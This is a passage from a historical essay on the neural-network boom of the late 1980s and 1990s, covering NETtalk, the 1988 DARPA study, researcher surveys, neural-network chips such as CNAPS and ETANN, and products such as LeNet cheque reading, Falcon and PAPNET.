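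These figures count phonemes, and a word is wrong if any of its phonemes is wrong. If errors were random, a network that got 78 percent of phonemes right would pronounce only about 29 percent of five-phoneme words correctly. A network without hidden units, which has one layer of trainable weights and which researchers could have trained in 1960, reached 82 percent on the common words. Backpropagation accounts for the rise to 98 percent. That is a large cut in errors, but a smaller part of the performance than the demonstration suggested.

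Sejnowski and Rosenberg had a good argument that the network was not simply memorising. Random changes of up to 0.5 in each weight did little harm, so four bits per weight were enough, and the whole network came to about 80,000 bits. The dictionary took up nearly two million, too many for the network to have memorised it. By the same measure, though, the 1,024 words of the child's speech need only about 100,000 bits, not far above what the network could hold. For that speech, the 78 percent accuracy on new text is better evidence that the network had learned something general.

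People immediately compared NETtalk with DECtalk, a commercial system from the Digital Equipment Corporation. DECtalk looked up common and irregular words in a table of about a million bits and applied hand-written rules to the rest. DECtalk was more accurate, but enthusiasts pointed out that it had taken about 15 years of research, whereas Sejnowski and Rosenberg had developed NETtalk in a summer. Dennis Klatt, whose research DECtalk was based on, replied in DARPA's 1988 study that the part that turned letters into phonemes had taken only three years.

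Klatt's figure is the fairer one, because it covers only the part of DECtalk that NETtalk replaced. In the demonstrations, Sejnowski and Rosenberg fed their network's phonemes into DECtalk's synthesiser, which produced the voice. The one-summer figure for NETtalk also excludes the work of the linguists who had transcribed the child's speech and compiled the dictionary. Even so, taking one summer rather than three years was impressive for a program that contained no rules of English pronunciation.

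An introduction to a reprint of Sejnowski and Rosenberg's first report described NETtalk as seeming "close to a real application", but nobody developed it into a product. Sejnowski and Rosenberg had not set out to build one, and wrote that their main goal was to explore how networks encode information rather than to achieve perfect performance.

### How fast the field grew

Conference attendance gives a rough idea of the rush.

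| Meeting | Attendance |
|---|---|
| Santa Barbara, 1985 | 60 |
| Snowbird, Utah, April 1986 | 160 |
| San Diego, June 1987 | 1,500 or about 2,000 |
| Denver, November 1987 | About 750 |
| Second meeting in the San Diego series, 1988 | 2,200 |

The organisers at Snowbird had prepared for two and a half times the previous year's numbers and still turned away people they thought deserved a place. A 1988 account by Schwartz puts attendance at San Diego at 1,500, while DARPA gives the higher figure. Either is more than nine times the attendance at Snowbird, partly because San Diego was an open conference with 25 vendors showing products, while Snowbird was a small scientific workshop.

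The International Neural Network Society, announced at San Diego, had 1,200 members by the end of 1987 and 3,500 by 1989. According to The Scientist's *Neural Nets Are Sparking Heated Debates Among Their Enthusiasts*, Caltech and the Marine Biological Laboratory had to turn students away from courses in the subject. Wallich's *Two Societies Wage War Over Fertile Turf Of Hot, Young Field* describes two organisations competing to run the field's conferences and publish its journals.

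Counts of researchers measure the field's growth better than crowd sizes do. Michael Rappa and Koenraad Debackere, who studied how scientific fields form, assembled 2,740 abstracts published between 1969 and 1988 for *The emergence of a new technology* (1989). Olazaran, drawing on that paper, reports growth from about 200 researchers to 1,200 between 1986 and 1988. He also gives a growth rate of 60 percent, which can't be a yearly rate over those two years, because a sixfold increase at that pace takes almost four. The number of researchers is also uncertain, because Rappa and Debackere later found more than 3,000 names in the publications of 1988 and 1989. By all these counts, the field grew several times over in a few years.

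### Bootleggers and bandwagoners

In February 1990 Rappa and Debackere sent a twelve-page questionnaire to every neural-network researcher whose address they could find. They received 720 replies, a response rate of 38.4 percent. Three quarters of the respondents had entered the field since 1984. Of the 700 respondents in the version of the data that Olazaran used, 150 had entered in 1986 and 160 in 1987. The apparent drop in entries after 1987 is only because they surveyed people who had published by 1989, and most of the newest arrivals had not.

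Rappa and Debackere (1991) named the two groups in *Bootleggers and bandwagoners*. Bootleggers entered the field early, when there was little money or approval for the work, and bandwagoners entered while it was growing rapidly. In other papers, the two researchers call the bootleggers pioneers.

Bootleggers gave more weight to the intellectual appeal of neural networks as a reason for entering the field, while bandwagoners gave more weight to the opinions of leading researchers, other people's successes, the chance of recognition, the availability of funding and a lack of other topics to pursue. Bandwagoners also cared more about how many people were in the field and how fast it was growing. Rappa and Debackere (1995), in *An Analysis of Entry and Persistence Among Scientists in an Emerging Field*, found that the difference between the groups remained after they controlled for generation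 and experience.

Bootleggers were also more likely to have started as students. Among 377 respondents in academic jobs, nearly 70 percent of the bootleggers had, compared with about 54 percent of the bandwagoners. Students may have had less to lose because they had no reputation to protect and no grants to win. But Rappa and Debackere found few differences in motive between students and graduates within either group, so youth alone does not explain how the bootleggers differed from the bandwagoners.

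The most striking difference was that bootleggers expected to stay in the field for more than ten years, and bandwagoners for two to five, if progress continued at its current rate. This comparison is biased in the bootleggers' favor. Anyone who had tried neural networks in the 1970s and given up was no longer publishing on them in 1988 and did not receive a questionnaire, so the early group included only people who had already persisted. People also tend to remember their motives as purer than they were. The bandwagoners' answer needs less caution because it concerns the future and is not especially flattering. It meant that most people in the field in 1990 were prepared to leave by about 1995 unless progress picked up.

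### Whether acceptance came before growth

Olazaran argues that all this growth resulted from the field's acceptance rather than causing it. In his account, people, journals and money arrived only after backpropagation had reopened the controversy over perceptrons and neural networks had become respectable again. The dates fit reasonably well, since the survey shows that entry into the field peaked in 1986 and 1987.

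Interest was already growing before the *Nature* paper on backpropagation appeared in October 1986. The Snowbird meeting was turning people away that April, although reports of the method were circulating by then, and Hopfield had been attracting physicists for four years. By 1990, physical scientists made up 19 percent of the researchers surveyed and electrical engineers 34 percent, against 18 percent for computer scientists. Many newcomers therefore came from disciplines where symbolic AI had never been dominant, and they did not need the approval of its researchers.

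Olazaran's claim is also hard to reconcile with his own explanation of the 1960s, in which arguments end when one side has gathered enough money, colleagues and students. If gaining supporters can end an argument, it should also be able to help reopen one. The survey suggests that it did. Bandwagoners said that other people's success and the growth of the field had influenced them, so each group of arrivals made the next more likely.

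At Snowbird, nobody recognised Bernard Widrow until a speaker mentioned something "Widrow" had done in 1963 and he raised his hand. Widrow told Olazaran that some of the papers made sense and some did not, but "no-one was being terribly critical". He went home determined to return to neural networks. The technical results had at first persuaded a small group, and their enthusiasm then attracted people who had examined the results much less closely.

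Tomaso Poggio, a vision researcher at MIT, joked about a virus that infected brain scientists every 20 years: Gestalt psychology in the 1920s, cybernetics in the 1940s, perceptrons in the 1960s and now neural networks. He thought neural networks had a good chance of going "the way of perceptrons" once the hype disappeared. In 1988 Minsky and Papert published a new edition of *Perceptrons* with fresh criticism of backpropagation. Minsky also spoke at that year's big conference, opening with "Everybody seems to think I'm the devil." Some of the audience took the talk for an apology, but most of it repeated the criticism. This time few people left the field because of it. Researchers could now train hidden layers, which answered the strongest of the old objections, and the field had grown too large for two critics to discourage.

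## 1987 to 1993: defence programmes, venture capital and special-purpose chips

The rush of researchers soon caught the attention of DARPA, which had favoured symbolic AI since the 1960s. In the summer of 1987 Jasper Lupo, who managed the agency's work on automatic target recognition, asked a few advisers to plan a neural-network initiative. They proposed a call for position papers, followed by a national study. The call brought in almost 300 papers. Lupo agreed to the plan because the armed services were starting their own projects, Europe and Japan were publicising theirs, and people disagreed about whether neural networks would begin a new era in computing or their supporters were repeating old promises.

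MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran the study under Widrow from October 1987 to February 1988. Five panels examined existing technology, theory, simulation tools, applications and future hardware, and a sixth drew up a programme for DARPA. The panels met almost daily and heard about 250 presentations, including one from Marvin Minsky. The physicist Richard Feynman also spoke to them. He asked what neural networks were good for, how anyone knew, and how well other techniques did the same things, and these questions came up repeatedly.

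Many of the participants had a stake in the answers. At least four of the ten people on the simulation panel worked for companies that built machines for running neural networks. The applications panel included Charles Elbaum of Nestor, whose software was under review.

Widrow treated hype as an obstacle to DARPA's involvement. He thought the subject attracted hype because researchers talked about modelling the brain and building computers from brain-like parts, which sounds sensational however careful the work is. In this context, he complained of a "dark shadow" over the field. To escape it, he wrote, neural networks would have to solve important and difficult problems "in a unique and superior way".

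### Four systems in use

Of the 77 applications that the panels heard about, 31 or so dealt with vision. Only four of the 77 had reached customers.

| System | Developer | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive channel equaliser | Telephone engineers | Stabilised voice signals in virtually all long-distance telephone systems |
| Risk analysis | Nestor | Assessed loan applicants, learning from loans that earlier borrowers had repaid or defaulted on |
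| Word recogniser | Intel | Recognised a vocabulary of 100 words |
| Process monitor | GTE, a telephone and electronics company | Watched the sensors on a fluorescent-bulb production line and stopped the line if something went wrong |

The equaliser was perhaps the greatest commercial success of any neural network up to then, but it consisted of a single unit and used the kind of learning Widrow and Hoff developed in 1960. GTE's monitor had one layer, and GTE was still installing it. Nestor's loan program used the company's own method, which surrounds stored examples with regions and shrinks any region that gives a wrong answer. At least three of the four systems therefore did not use backpropagation, the method that had drawn so many people into the field.

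Backpropagation did better in the laboratory. Terrence Sejnowski described a network that learned to tell sonar echoes of a metal cylinder from those of a rock, as a step towards detecting mines. It had 60 inputs and up to 24 hidden units. After about 30,000 training trials on 104 echoes, it classified 90 percent of another 104 correctly, which compared well with human operators and conventional programs. Richard Lippmann of Lincoln Laboratory trained a network to distinguish ten vowels spoken by 67 men, women and children, with an error rate equal to the best conventional classifier's.

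These results were respectable, but they only matched existing methods, and Widrow had asked for superiority. The panels also declined to conclude that neural networks would be cheaper to develop, even though nobody has to write rules for them. Too little was known about how long a large network would take to train, and designing one might take as much effort as writing a conventional program.

### A fly as the yardstick

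The panels measured speed in interconnects per second, counting one multiplication and one addition for each connection. They estimated that the human brain has 100 trillion connections, each working about 100 times a second, or 10 million billion interconnects per second in total. The figure for a fly was about a billion. Simulators at the time typically reached about 10 million, a hundredth of the fly's speed.

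| Machine | Connections it could store | Interconnects per second |
|---|---|---|
| IBM PC/AT personal computer | 100,000 | 25,000 |
| Sun 3 workstation | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| Warp, a parallel computer | 320,000 | 10 million |
| Cray X-MP supercomputer | 2 million | 50 million |
| MX-1/16, an experimental parallel computer (projected) | 50 million | 120 million |

NETtalk had about 18,300 connections. At these speeds, a PC/AT would need about three quarters of a second to find the sound of one letter, while a Cray could handle some 2,700 letters a second. Training takes longer because of the backward pass. Another network, which filled in the outline of a tank partly hidden by trees, had 17 million connections and ran on a VAX minicomputer at roughly 100,000 interconnects per second. A single pass would have taken almost three minutes.

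The hardware panel was optimistic about the next five or six years. It expected machines with up to 10 billion stored connections and speeds of a trillion interconnects per second. These would use chips made of gallium arsenide, which can switch faster than silicon, and eventually devices that calculate with light. But this progress depended on a balanced programme of investment. The study concluded that without better machines, the field would "once again drift off into the wilderness".

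That warning is hard to reconcile with the study's own survey of applications, which found that existing systems used only a small part of the computing power already available. The panels explained this by saying that researchers without grants had chosen problems small enough for cheap personal computers. This is plausible, and the tank network shows that some people did need more power. But the companies represented on the simulation panel stood to gain from a finding that the field needed better simulators.

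A February 1989 Popular Science article, reprinted as *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond*, reported DARPA's projection that electronic networks could approach the complexity of a bee's nervous system within five years. Craig Fields, the agency's deputy director of research, thought this would be enough: "Bees are pretty smart compared with smart weapons."

This was not absurd as a forecast of speed alone. By 1991 a single commercial chip, made of ordinary silicon rather than gallium arsenide, could exceed the fly's billion interconnects per second. But nobody could make the chip do what a fly does. Interconnects per second measure only how much arithmetic a machine can do, and researchers also needed to know which connections to build and what to train them on.

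### From $390 million to $33 million

The study led to a proposal for a programme of $390 million over eight years. Widrow had wanted to ask for nearly $2 billion, according to a press report that Olazaran quotes. When the plan became public at the San Diego conference in July 1988, Lupo reportedly told the audience that the technology was "more important than the atom bomb".

DARPA approved $33 million for an exploratory programme and would decide on further spending only after seeing the results. Olazaran gives the programme's length as 28 months, but the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported 17 months when the Pentagon announced it that November. Annual funding would therefore average about $14 million or $23 million, in either case less than half the $49 million a year in the proposal.

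DARPA had reason to be careful. According to the same press account, it had put $500 million into AI over the previous ten years, and the market for expert systems was now weakening. Fields called the new programme a gamble. Small networks had achieved modest results on small problems, and the agency believed that large networks would achieve much more on large problems. "The theory of neural nets is not good enough to support that statement," he said, so DARPA would have to find out by experiment.

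Fields's remark reflects what was known in 1988 better than Lupo's does. The belief was not foolish, and companies would stake far larger sums on it three decades later. By then they could measure how errors fell as networks grew, while Fields had neither such measurements nor computers large enough to make them.

The programme's three goals were better theory, better hardware and a comparison of neural networks with symbolic AI, signal processing and control theory. The comparison was, in effect, meant to answer Feynman's last question. The Scientist's *Funding Briefs* listed sonar, continuous speech and automatic target recognition as the first test problems. Researchers would compare the speed, accuracy and cost of neural networks with those of Bayesian classifiers, which pick the most probable category given the data.

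Accounts of how neural networks compared with conventional methods differ. Alspector and Dietterich (2020), in *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning*, write that evaluations on speech, targets and sonar showed "clear superiority", and that the early successes led to a full-scale programme lasting eight years in all. However, Joshua Alspector had served on the study's hardware panel, and DARPA supported the article. Yuchun Lee and Lippmann, in *Practical Characteristics of Neural Network and Conventional Pattern Classifiers*, tested eight neural and conventional methods on two speech problems and two artificial ones, and found statistically equivalent error rates on almost all of them. Lippmann was a neural-network enthusiast who had edited the study's volume on theory, so his report of equivalent results deserves more weight than a general claim of superiority made thirty years later. Neural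 networks may still have performed better on the sonar and target problems, which Lee and Lippmann did not test.

DARPA's decision to commit $33 million made the field respectable to other funders. By 1989 the National Science Foundation, the Office of Naval Research, the Air Force's research office, NASA and the National Institutes of Health had started neural-network programmes. When DARPA refused to fund Frank Rosenblatt in the 1960s, he had almost nowhere else to turn, but his successors had several alternatives in the United States and abroad.

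### Europe and Japan

Lupo had cited foreign programmes as a reason for an American one, but the study exaggerated at least one of them. It described ESPRIT II, the second phase of the European Community's information-technology programme, as "neural network-oriented", although neural networks were a small part of it. The Scientist's *Esprit Funds 2nd Phase of Work* put its total funding at $4 billion, including matching money from companies, for work ranging from microelectronics to office automation.

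The two main neural-network projects in ESPRIT II began around 1989. One of them, ANNIE, was coordinated by a partner in Didcot, England, and aimed to find out which industrial problems suited neural networks. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, ANNIE's members worked on inspecting solder joints, testing pressure vessels with ultrasound, steering a roving vehicle and scheduling airline crews. They produced prototypes and a handbook, and planned to turn the crew scheduler into a product.

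PYGMALION, whose coordinator was based near Paris, had the more political aim of giving Europe its own technology for neural computing. According to the project's CORDIS entry, its researchers designed a programming language, assembled a library of well-known network models, and built and tested a demonstration chip. Treleaven's *Neural Computing and the GALATEA Project* describes plans for a successor, GALATEA, to extend this software into a complete European neurocomputer, including special hardware. ESPRIT eventually supported about thirty projects in the field. Much of the research was good, but few of the results reached everyday use.

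West Germany began the largest national programme in Europe in 1988. Its research ministry was willing to fund work that drew on both neural networks and symbolic AI. One group wanted to combine the two in a six-jointed robot arm for assembly work, and another tried to extract explicit rules from trained networks.

Japan's plans looked the most threatening to Americans, because its Fifth Generation project of the 1980s had already set off a race to build computers for symbolic AI. The Scientist's *Industry Briefs* reported that the trade ministry, MITI, wanted a group of experts to study neural-network computers, and by 1991 observers expected a "Sixth Generation" programme to include them. In October 1991 MITI renamed its planned ten-year programme Real World Computing, according to *MITI Briefing about Real World Computing Program* (Kahaner, 1992). The programme replaced the Fifth Generation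 project, but *MITI´s real world computing program* (Kahaner, 1992) described its purpose as laying the technical foundations for the information society of the twenty-first century, a goal broad enough to include neural networks without depending on their success.

### The start-ups and their investors

Private investors were looking into neural networks at the same time as DARPA. In November 1987 the study's panels heard about a review of the field for Merrill Pickard, a venture capital firm. In January 1988 Oliver Curme of Battery Ventures spoke to them about financing a neural-network company. The panels found that several start-ups had appeared within about a year, some with substantial venture capital.

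Three companies show how different the businesses were.

- HNC, the Hecht-Nielsen Neurocomputer Corporation, started in San Diego in 1986. It sold circuit boards that plugged into personal computers, and software to run on them.
- Nestor, in Providence, Rhode Island, was older. Charles Elbaum and Leon Cooper, physicists at Brown University, had founded it in 1975, after Cooper shared a Nobel Prize for explaining superconductivity. It sold software that ran on ordinary computers.
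- Synaptics, founded in California in 1986, designed analogue chips. One of its founders, Carver Mead of Caltech, modelled circuits on the retina and the inner ear.

In DARPA's comparison, HNC's early ANZA board reached 45,000 interconnects per second, less than twice the speed of a PC/AT and well below that of a Sun workstation. But many of HNC's customers probably cared more about convenience than speed, because the start-ups concentrated on products that let people teach themselves about neural networks and experiment with them. Selling such products was a sensible way to earn money early in a boom, but sales reflected how many people were curious about the technology, and customers might not buy again once they had satisfied their curiosity.

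Johnson, in *Neural Network Startups Proliferate Across The U.S*, counted dozens of small companies and called the competition for investment "perhaps the sternest test of all". That competition was a poor test of the technology, because venture capitalists fund products that do not yet exist and expect many of them to fail. They invested because they thought a few companies might grow very large.

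Bigger companies also joined in. In early 1989 Popular Science reported that more than 100 companies were working on neural networks, including IBM, AT&T, Texas Instruments, Fujitsu and the Nippon Electric Company. Olazaran reported an estimated 300 vendors of neural-network products worldwide by December 1990, but considered the business to be in its early stages. The two figures measure different things, so they can't show how fast the industry grew, and neither shows how many customers had a neural network in regular use.

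### Calculating with currents

Most of these products were software. Tom Schwartz, a consultant in California, estimated that 99 percent of what people called neural networks were simulations on conventional processors. These processors work through the connections more or less one after another, but the units in a layer do not depend on each other, so chip designers wanted to build hardware in which they could all calculate at once.

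In 1989 Intel presented an analogue chip called ETANN, the "electrically trainable analog neural network". An analogue chip uses the physical behaviour of its circuits to do arithmetic. The current through a resistor is the voltage across it multiplied by its conductance, a measure of how easily it lets current pass. If the voltage represents an input and the conductance represents a weight, the current is their product. Where wires meet, their currents add, which gives the weighted sum.

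Suppose two inputs of 2 volts and 1 volt pass through conductances of 0.3 and 0.5 millisiemens. The currents are 0.6 and 0.5 milliamps, and the wire where they meet carries 1.1 milliamps. A thousand inputs would take hardly any longer than two, because all the currents flow at the same time.

ETANN had 10,240 connections. Its circuits were more complex than plain resistors, partly because weights can be negative. It stored the weights as electric charge on "floating gates", insulated parts of the chip that some kinds of memory also use to keep data when the power is off. During training, an external computer calculated the corrections and adjusted the charges.

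The weakness of this approach is that no two transistors are exactly alike, so the same weights can give slightly different answers on two copies of a chip. Small errors in the currents also limit the precision of the sums, and engineers have to convert the signals before a digital computer can use them.

### CNAPS and the digital alternative

Adaptive Solutions, which Dan Hammerstrom helped to found in Oregon, avoided these problems by making digital chips. In *CNAPS*, Hammerstrom and Tahara (1991) argued that digital chips were more precise, more flexible, and easier to manufacture and connect to other equipment. Their chip contained 64 simple processors, each with its own 4 kilobytes of memory for weights. All 64 carried out the same instruction at the same time.

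To run a layer, one processor broadcasts the output of its unit to all the others. Every processor multiplies that number by its own weight and adds the product to a running total. Then the next processor broadcasts, and so on. Two layers of 64 units have 64 × 64 = 4,096 connections between them, but the chip needs only 64 broadcasts, each taking one clock cycle. At 25 million cycles per second, 64 processors can handle 1.6 billion connections per second.

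To save money, the designers used whole numbers of 8 or 16 bits instead of the longer numbers common in scientific computing, after finding that 16 bits made no appreciable difference to NETtalk. They also reduced the waste from flaws, which were likely in a chip an inch across with 11 million transistors. They put 80 processors on each chip and switched off the faulty ones, so up to 16 could fail without ruining the chip.

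Sejnowski told audiences that his computer learned to pronounce English overnight. Hammerstrom and Tahara later reported that a single chip trained a version of his network, NETtalk, with 64 hidden units in six seconds. They also gave speeds for backpropagation on other machines, measured in connections updated per second.

| Machine | Connections corrected per second |
|---|---|
| Cray 2 supercomputer | 7 million |
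| Warp | 20 million |
| Connection Machine, a massively parallel computer | 40 million |
| Four CNAPS chips | 1,067 million |

These are the manufacturer's figures, and the gap of about 150 times between four chips and a Cray 2 probably overstates the advantage of CNAPS, because it compares a program tuned for a new chip with whatever programs people had written for the older machines. On NETtalk, one chip corrected 183 million connections per second, below the average of 267 million per chip for the four chips in the table. A likely reason is that NETtalk has only 26 output units. If each processor handles one unit, 38 of the 64 are idle while the chip calculates the output layer. Even so, the chip was remarkably fast for its price and size.

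### Why ordinary processors overtook them

In *Neurocomputing hardware*, Hammerstrom and Rehfuss (1993) described three commercial examples, CNAPS, ETANN and a character-reading chip from Synaptics. Intel also produced the Ni1000, a low-precision digital chip. Hammerstrom later said DARPA played a key role in funding and guiding the work at Adaptive Solutions and Intel. None of these chips became a standard part of computers.

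Alspector and Dietterich blame Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors manufacturers could fit on a chip. In a personal recollection printed with their article, Hammerstrom makes the same point from a business perspective, that there was little reason to design a new kind of processor when moving to the next manufacturing process would double performance for the price.

If ordinary processors double in value for money every two years, a special-purpose chip that starts with a tenfold advantage loses it after 3.3 doublings, or less than seven years. Scott Fahlman of Carnegie Mellon University estimated in 1989 that building a chip for just one network could take two or three years, so almost half of that time might pass before anyone could buy the chip.

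Makers of special-purpose chips could also use the new manufacturing processes, but each redesign was expensive and they had few sales to pay for it. Intel could spread the cost of its general-purpose processors over millions of personal computers. Existing programs also ran faster on each new Intel processor without being rewritten, whereas a program written for CNAPS ran only on CNAPS.

Moore's law is only part of the explanation. Graphics processors are also specialised, but they succeeded despite Moore's law because people bought them in huge numbers to play video games. Neural-network chips had no comparable market. Most networks that people wanted to use in 1990 were small enough to run on a personal computer, and none of the four fielded systems in the DARPA study had needed special neural-network hardware.

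## 1989 to 2005: the products that worked and why interest fell

Neural networks came into commercial use in the 1990s, running without special chips and usually as one part of a larger program. One of these products was still on sale more than twenty years later. But university researchers were turning to other methods, and by 2000 papers with "neural networks" in the title were more likely to be rejected.

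### Postcodes and cheques

Yann LeCun joined AT&T's Bell Laboratories in 1988 and began applying convolutional networks to handwriting. The US Postal Service supplied scans from mail that had passed through Buffalo, New York. According to Guinness World Records' *First neural network to identify handwritten characters*, the team trained a network on 7,291 images, and it correctly identified 95 percent of another 2,007.

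*Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) reported that a system for reading postcode digits had an error rate of 1 percent if it could pass about 9 percent of the digits to a person. An American postcode has five digits, so if the rejected digits fell at random, the machine could read only about 62 percent (0.91⁵) of whole postcodes without help. The true share was probably higher, because badly written digits tend to occur in the same postcode.

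The network took the image itself as input, while most earlier systems used features, which were measurements of a character's shape that engineers had to choose and program again for each new problem.

A larger successor, LeNet-5, became the core of a cheque-reading machine described in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998). The program first finds the places on a cheque that might hold the amount. It then cuts the ink in each place into pieces in many ways, because touching digits are hard to separate. LeNet-5 scores every piece as one of 95 printable characters or as rubbish. The program discards any string that isn't a valid amount and picks the best-scoring one left, or leaves the cheque to a person if the confidence score is low.

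Banks considered a cheque-reading machine worthwhile once it could read half of all cheques with less than 1 percent error. On 646 business cheques, this one read 82 percent correctly, made errors on 1 percent and rejected 17 percent. Its predecessor had rejected 31 percent at the same error rate. The cheques were machine-printed, so the test is weak evidence of how well the machine read handwriting.

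NCR, a maker of banking equipment, built the system into its cheque readers, and several American banks had been using it since June 1996. The volume is uncertain because LeCun and colleagues give "millions" of cheques per month in one place and per day in others, but even the lower figure means the system was in large-scale use.

In Naval Research Reviews' *Science to Applications* (1995), Joel Davis of the Office of Naval Research wrote that most commercial character recognition systems used neural networks, but alongside more traditional methods. He expected these hybrids to be the main route to applications in the near term, and admitted that neural networks had "not yet revolutionized" the way people use computers.

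### Credit cards

HNC, a San Diego company that had started out selling neural-network boards, did better with a finished product. Its chief executive, John Mutch, recalled that the company had "stumbled upon" credit-card fraud in 1992, according to a transcript filed by Fair, Isaac (2002), the credit-scoring company that was about to merge with HNC. HNC's program, Falcon, compares each purchase with the cardholder's past behaviour and gives the bank a score for the likelihood of fraud before it approves the payment.

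Fraud detection suited neural networks. Banks had records of millions of purchases and eventually learned which ones were fraudulent, so they had plenty of training examples. They could also act on a score without knowing exactly how the network had calculated it, and a small improvement in accuracy was worth a lot of money.

American Banker's *Card Briefs* reported shortly before 2000 that 16 of the world's 25 largest card issuers used Falcon. CU Times' *Major vendor now bids to throw neural net over money launderers* (2001) reported that by October 2001 Falcon protected more than 400 million accounts, which made 65 percent of all card transactions. These figures probably came from HNC itself, but they describe far wider use than any neural network of the 1980s had achieved, except perhaps the one-unit equaliser in telephone lines. Falcon was still in use when FICO (2014), formerly Fair,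 Isaac, advertised that the system could check a purchase in 40 to 60 milliseconds.

HNC Software's revenue grew by an average of 56 percent a year from 1994 to 1998, according to its annual report to the US securities regulator (*Form 10-K*, 1999).

| Year | Revenue | Net income |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | $29.8 million | $3.1 million |
| 1995 | $43.7 million | $6.1 million |
| 1996 | $71.4 million | $11.9 million |
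| 1997 | $113.7 million | $17.6 million |
| 1998 | $178.6 million | $10.5 million |

The table covers all of HNC's revenue, not only sales of neural networks. HNC bought three other software companies in 1996 and 1997 and restated the earlier years to include them. Three products brought in 49.2 percent of revenue in 1998: Falcon, one that reviewed bills for injury claims, and one that managed shops' stock. HNC did not describe either of the last two as a neural network. All of its products for banks and lenders made up about a quarter of revenue, or some $45 million.

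HNC also told investors that it typically installed its products in two to six months, but in 2002 Mutch reported that customers had complained the fraud system took two years to get running and tune.

### Smear tests and gearboxes

PAPNET, from Neuromedical Systems of Suffern, New York, looked for signs of cervical cancer that a laboratory had missed. A person first examined the smear in the usual way. If the result was negative, the laboratory could send the slide to one of the company's centres, where a neural network picked out the 128 most abnormal-looking cells and enlarged them. A specialist then looked at the pictures, so the network never made the diagnosis.

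The Spokesman-Review's *Scientists Urge Approval Of Papnet* reported that PAPNET had caught 517 of 534 abnormal smears, or 97 percent, in a test of 1,247 smears. More than two fifths of the smears were abnormal, far more than a laboratory normally sees. Koss, Sherman and colleagues also reported that PAPNET reduced missed cases, in *Significant reduction in the rate of false-negative cervical smears*. The US Food and Drug Administration later let the company advertise that PAPNET would find at least 7.1 times as many missed abnormalities as a second look by a person, according to The Gray Sheet's *In Brief*.

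The FDA approved PAPNET in November 1995. The Gray Sheet reported in *Neuromedical Systems' Launching Papnet Analyzer Dec. 1* that its maker, Neuromedical Systems, planned to raise $75.1 million by selling shares and to charge laboratories $18 a slide. In Vivo's *Demise of a Wall Street Star* calls the share sale the most successful flotation of a diagnostics company that year. Neuromedical filed for bankruptcy in March 1999, and its competitors offered about $12 million for what was left.

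Cost and competition probably hurt PAPNET more than the network's accuracy did. Laboratories used PAPNET in addition to the ordinary examination, so it always added to their costs. If it turned up one missed abnormality in every 1,000 slides, each would cost $18,000 to find. A competing machine, AutoPap, won approval in 1998 to do the first screening itself. *The impact of digital imaging in the field of cytopathology* reports that AutoPap survived under another name, while PAPNET disappeared from the American market. Timing may also have hurt Neuromedical. Pharma Intelligence's *Neuromedical Systems, Inc* describes 1999 as a year when money for small diagnostics companies was becoming scarce.

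Other uses had only reached trials. Mark Gluck of Rutgers University trained a network on the vibrations of healthy helicopter gearboxes. The network compressed each vibration pattern in a narrow hidden layer and then reproduced it, so a badly reproduced pattern was unlike the healthy ones. Naval Research Reviews reported that the network had flagged a Marine Corps CH-46, in which engineers then found three possibly serious gear faults. This was a single success, without a count of false alarms, but the method did not need examples of every fault in advance.

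### What the forecasters expected

Market Intelligence Research Corp, a firm in Mountain View, California, made the boldest market forecast in about 1991. It predicted that sales of neural networks would grow by 46 percent a year until 1998, Tech Monitor reported. The firm put the 1991 market for neural networks and fuzzy logic, a method of reasoning with vague categories, at just over $300 million, split about equally. Its forecast therefore implied that neural-network sales would grow about 14-fold, from roughly $150 million to $2.1 billion. In 1992 Frost and Sullivan forecast growth of 45 percent and a world market of about 1 billion ECU (the forerunner of the euro), or about $1.27 billion, by 1996.

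In *Stimulation Initiative for European Neural Applications (SIENA)*, Kappen, Wiegerinck and colleagues estimated that neural-network sales in the European Union were worth 110 to 140 million ECU at the end of 1995 and were growing by 25 to 30 percent a year. They asked suppliers for their turnover and compared the results with a separate estimate of how many people worked in the business.

Europe's total isn't enough to disprove a worldwide forecast. If Europeans made up about a quarter of the market, their total was close to what Market Intelligence Research had predicted for 1995. The growth rate is stronger evidence against the forecast, since seven years at 25 to 30 percent multiplies sales by about five or six, not 14. Even that rate may be too high, because Kappen and colleagues, several of whom sold neural networks, reached fewer than a tenth of users.

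They blamed the "bizarre predictions of market size" on forecasters who had extrapolated from the steepest part of a rising curve. In their account, large companies first try out a new technology to see what it means for them, and this burst of spending looks like the start of a huge market. Sustained sales come later and grow more slowly.

Kappen and colleagues also collected about 150 working applications, after excluding many that were prototypes or marketing. DARPA's panels had found only four fielded systems in 1988. The two counts used different methods, but that doesn't explain such a large increase.

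American researchers and officials were still uneasy. In May 1994, 93 people met at a workshop run by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which Kemeny and Thakoor (1994) summarised in *A Decade of Neural Networks*. The participants could list successes, but they warned that without broad sales the field "may once again drift and possibly dissolve" into some other approach. They complained that people expected too much of neural networks and that non-specialists could not yet apply them to hard problems. When non-specialists tried and failed, their organisations often gave up on the technology.

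### Why deeper networks were hard to train

Networks with many layers were hard to train partly because of the vanishing gradient, which Sepp Hochreiter, a student in Munich, analysed in a 1991 thesis. As a correction passes back through the network, it is multiplied at each layer by the slope of the logistic function, which is at most 0.25. Over ten layers, this factor alone shrinks the correction to a millionth of its original size or less.

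The correction is also multiplied by a weight at each layer. Large weights don't reliably stop it from shrinking, because they push units towards the flat ends of the curve. Suppose a unit has a threshold of zero and a single input of 1. With a weight of 1, its output is 0.73 and its slope is 0.197, so the correction shrinks to about a fifth. A weight of 4 would offset a slope of 0.25, but it raises the output to 0.98, where the slope is only 0.018, so the correction shrinks to about 7%. In a real network, corrections from many paths add up, so they usually shrink less than in a single chain.

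LeCun and colleagues had a partial remedy by 1998. They used a curve that ran from negative to positive and kept signals at roughly their original strength. They also gave units with more inputs smaller random starting weights, so that the sums stayed on the steep part of the curve. With these precautions, LeNet-5 trained well despite its several layers. Vanishing gradients therefore discouraged people from building deep networks but did not justify abandoning neural networks altogether.

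The shortage of data was at least as serious. LeCun and colleagues describe the gap between a system's error on new examples and its error on the training examples as roughly

gap = k(h/P)^α

where P is the number of training examples, h is the system's capacity to fit complicated patterns, and k and α are constants. Researchers had found α to be between 0.5 and 1. Halving the gap therefore takes between two and four times as many examples, and a network with more capacity needs more examples to begin with.

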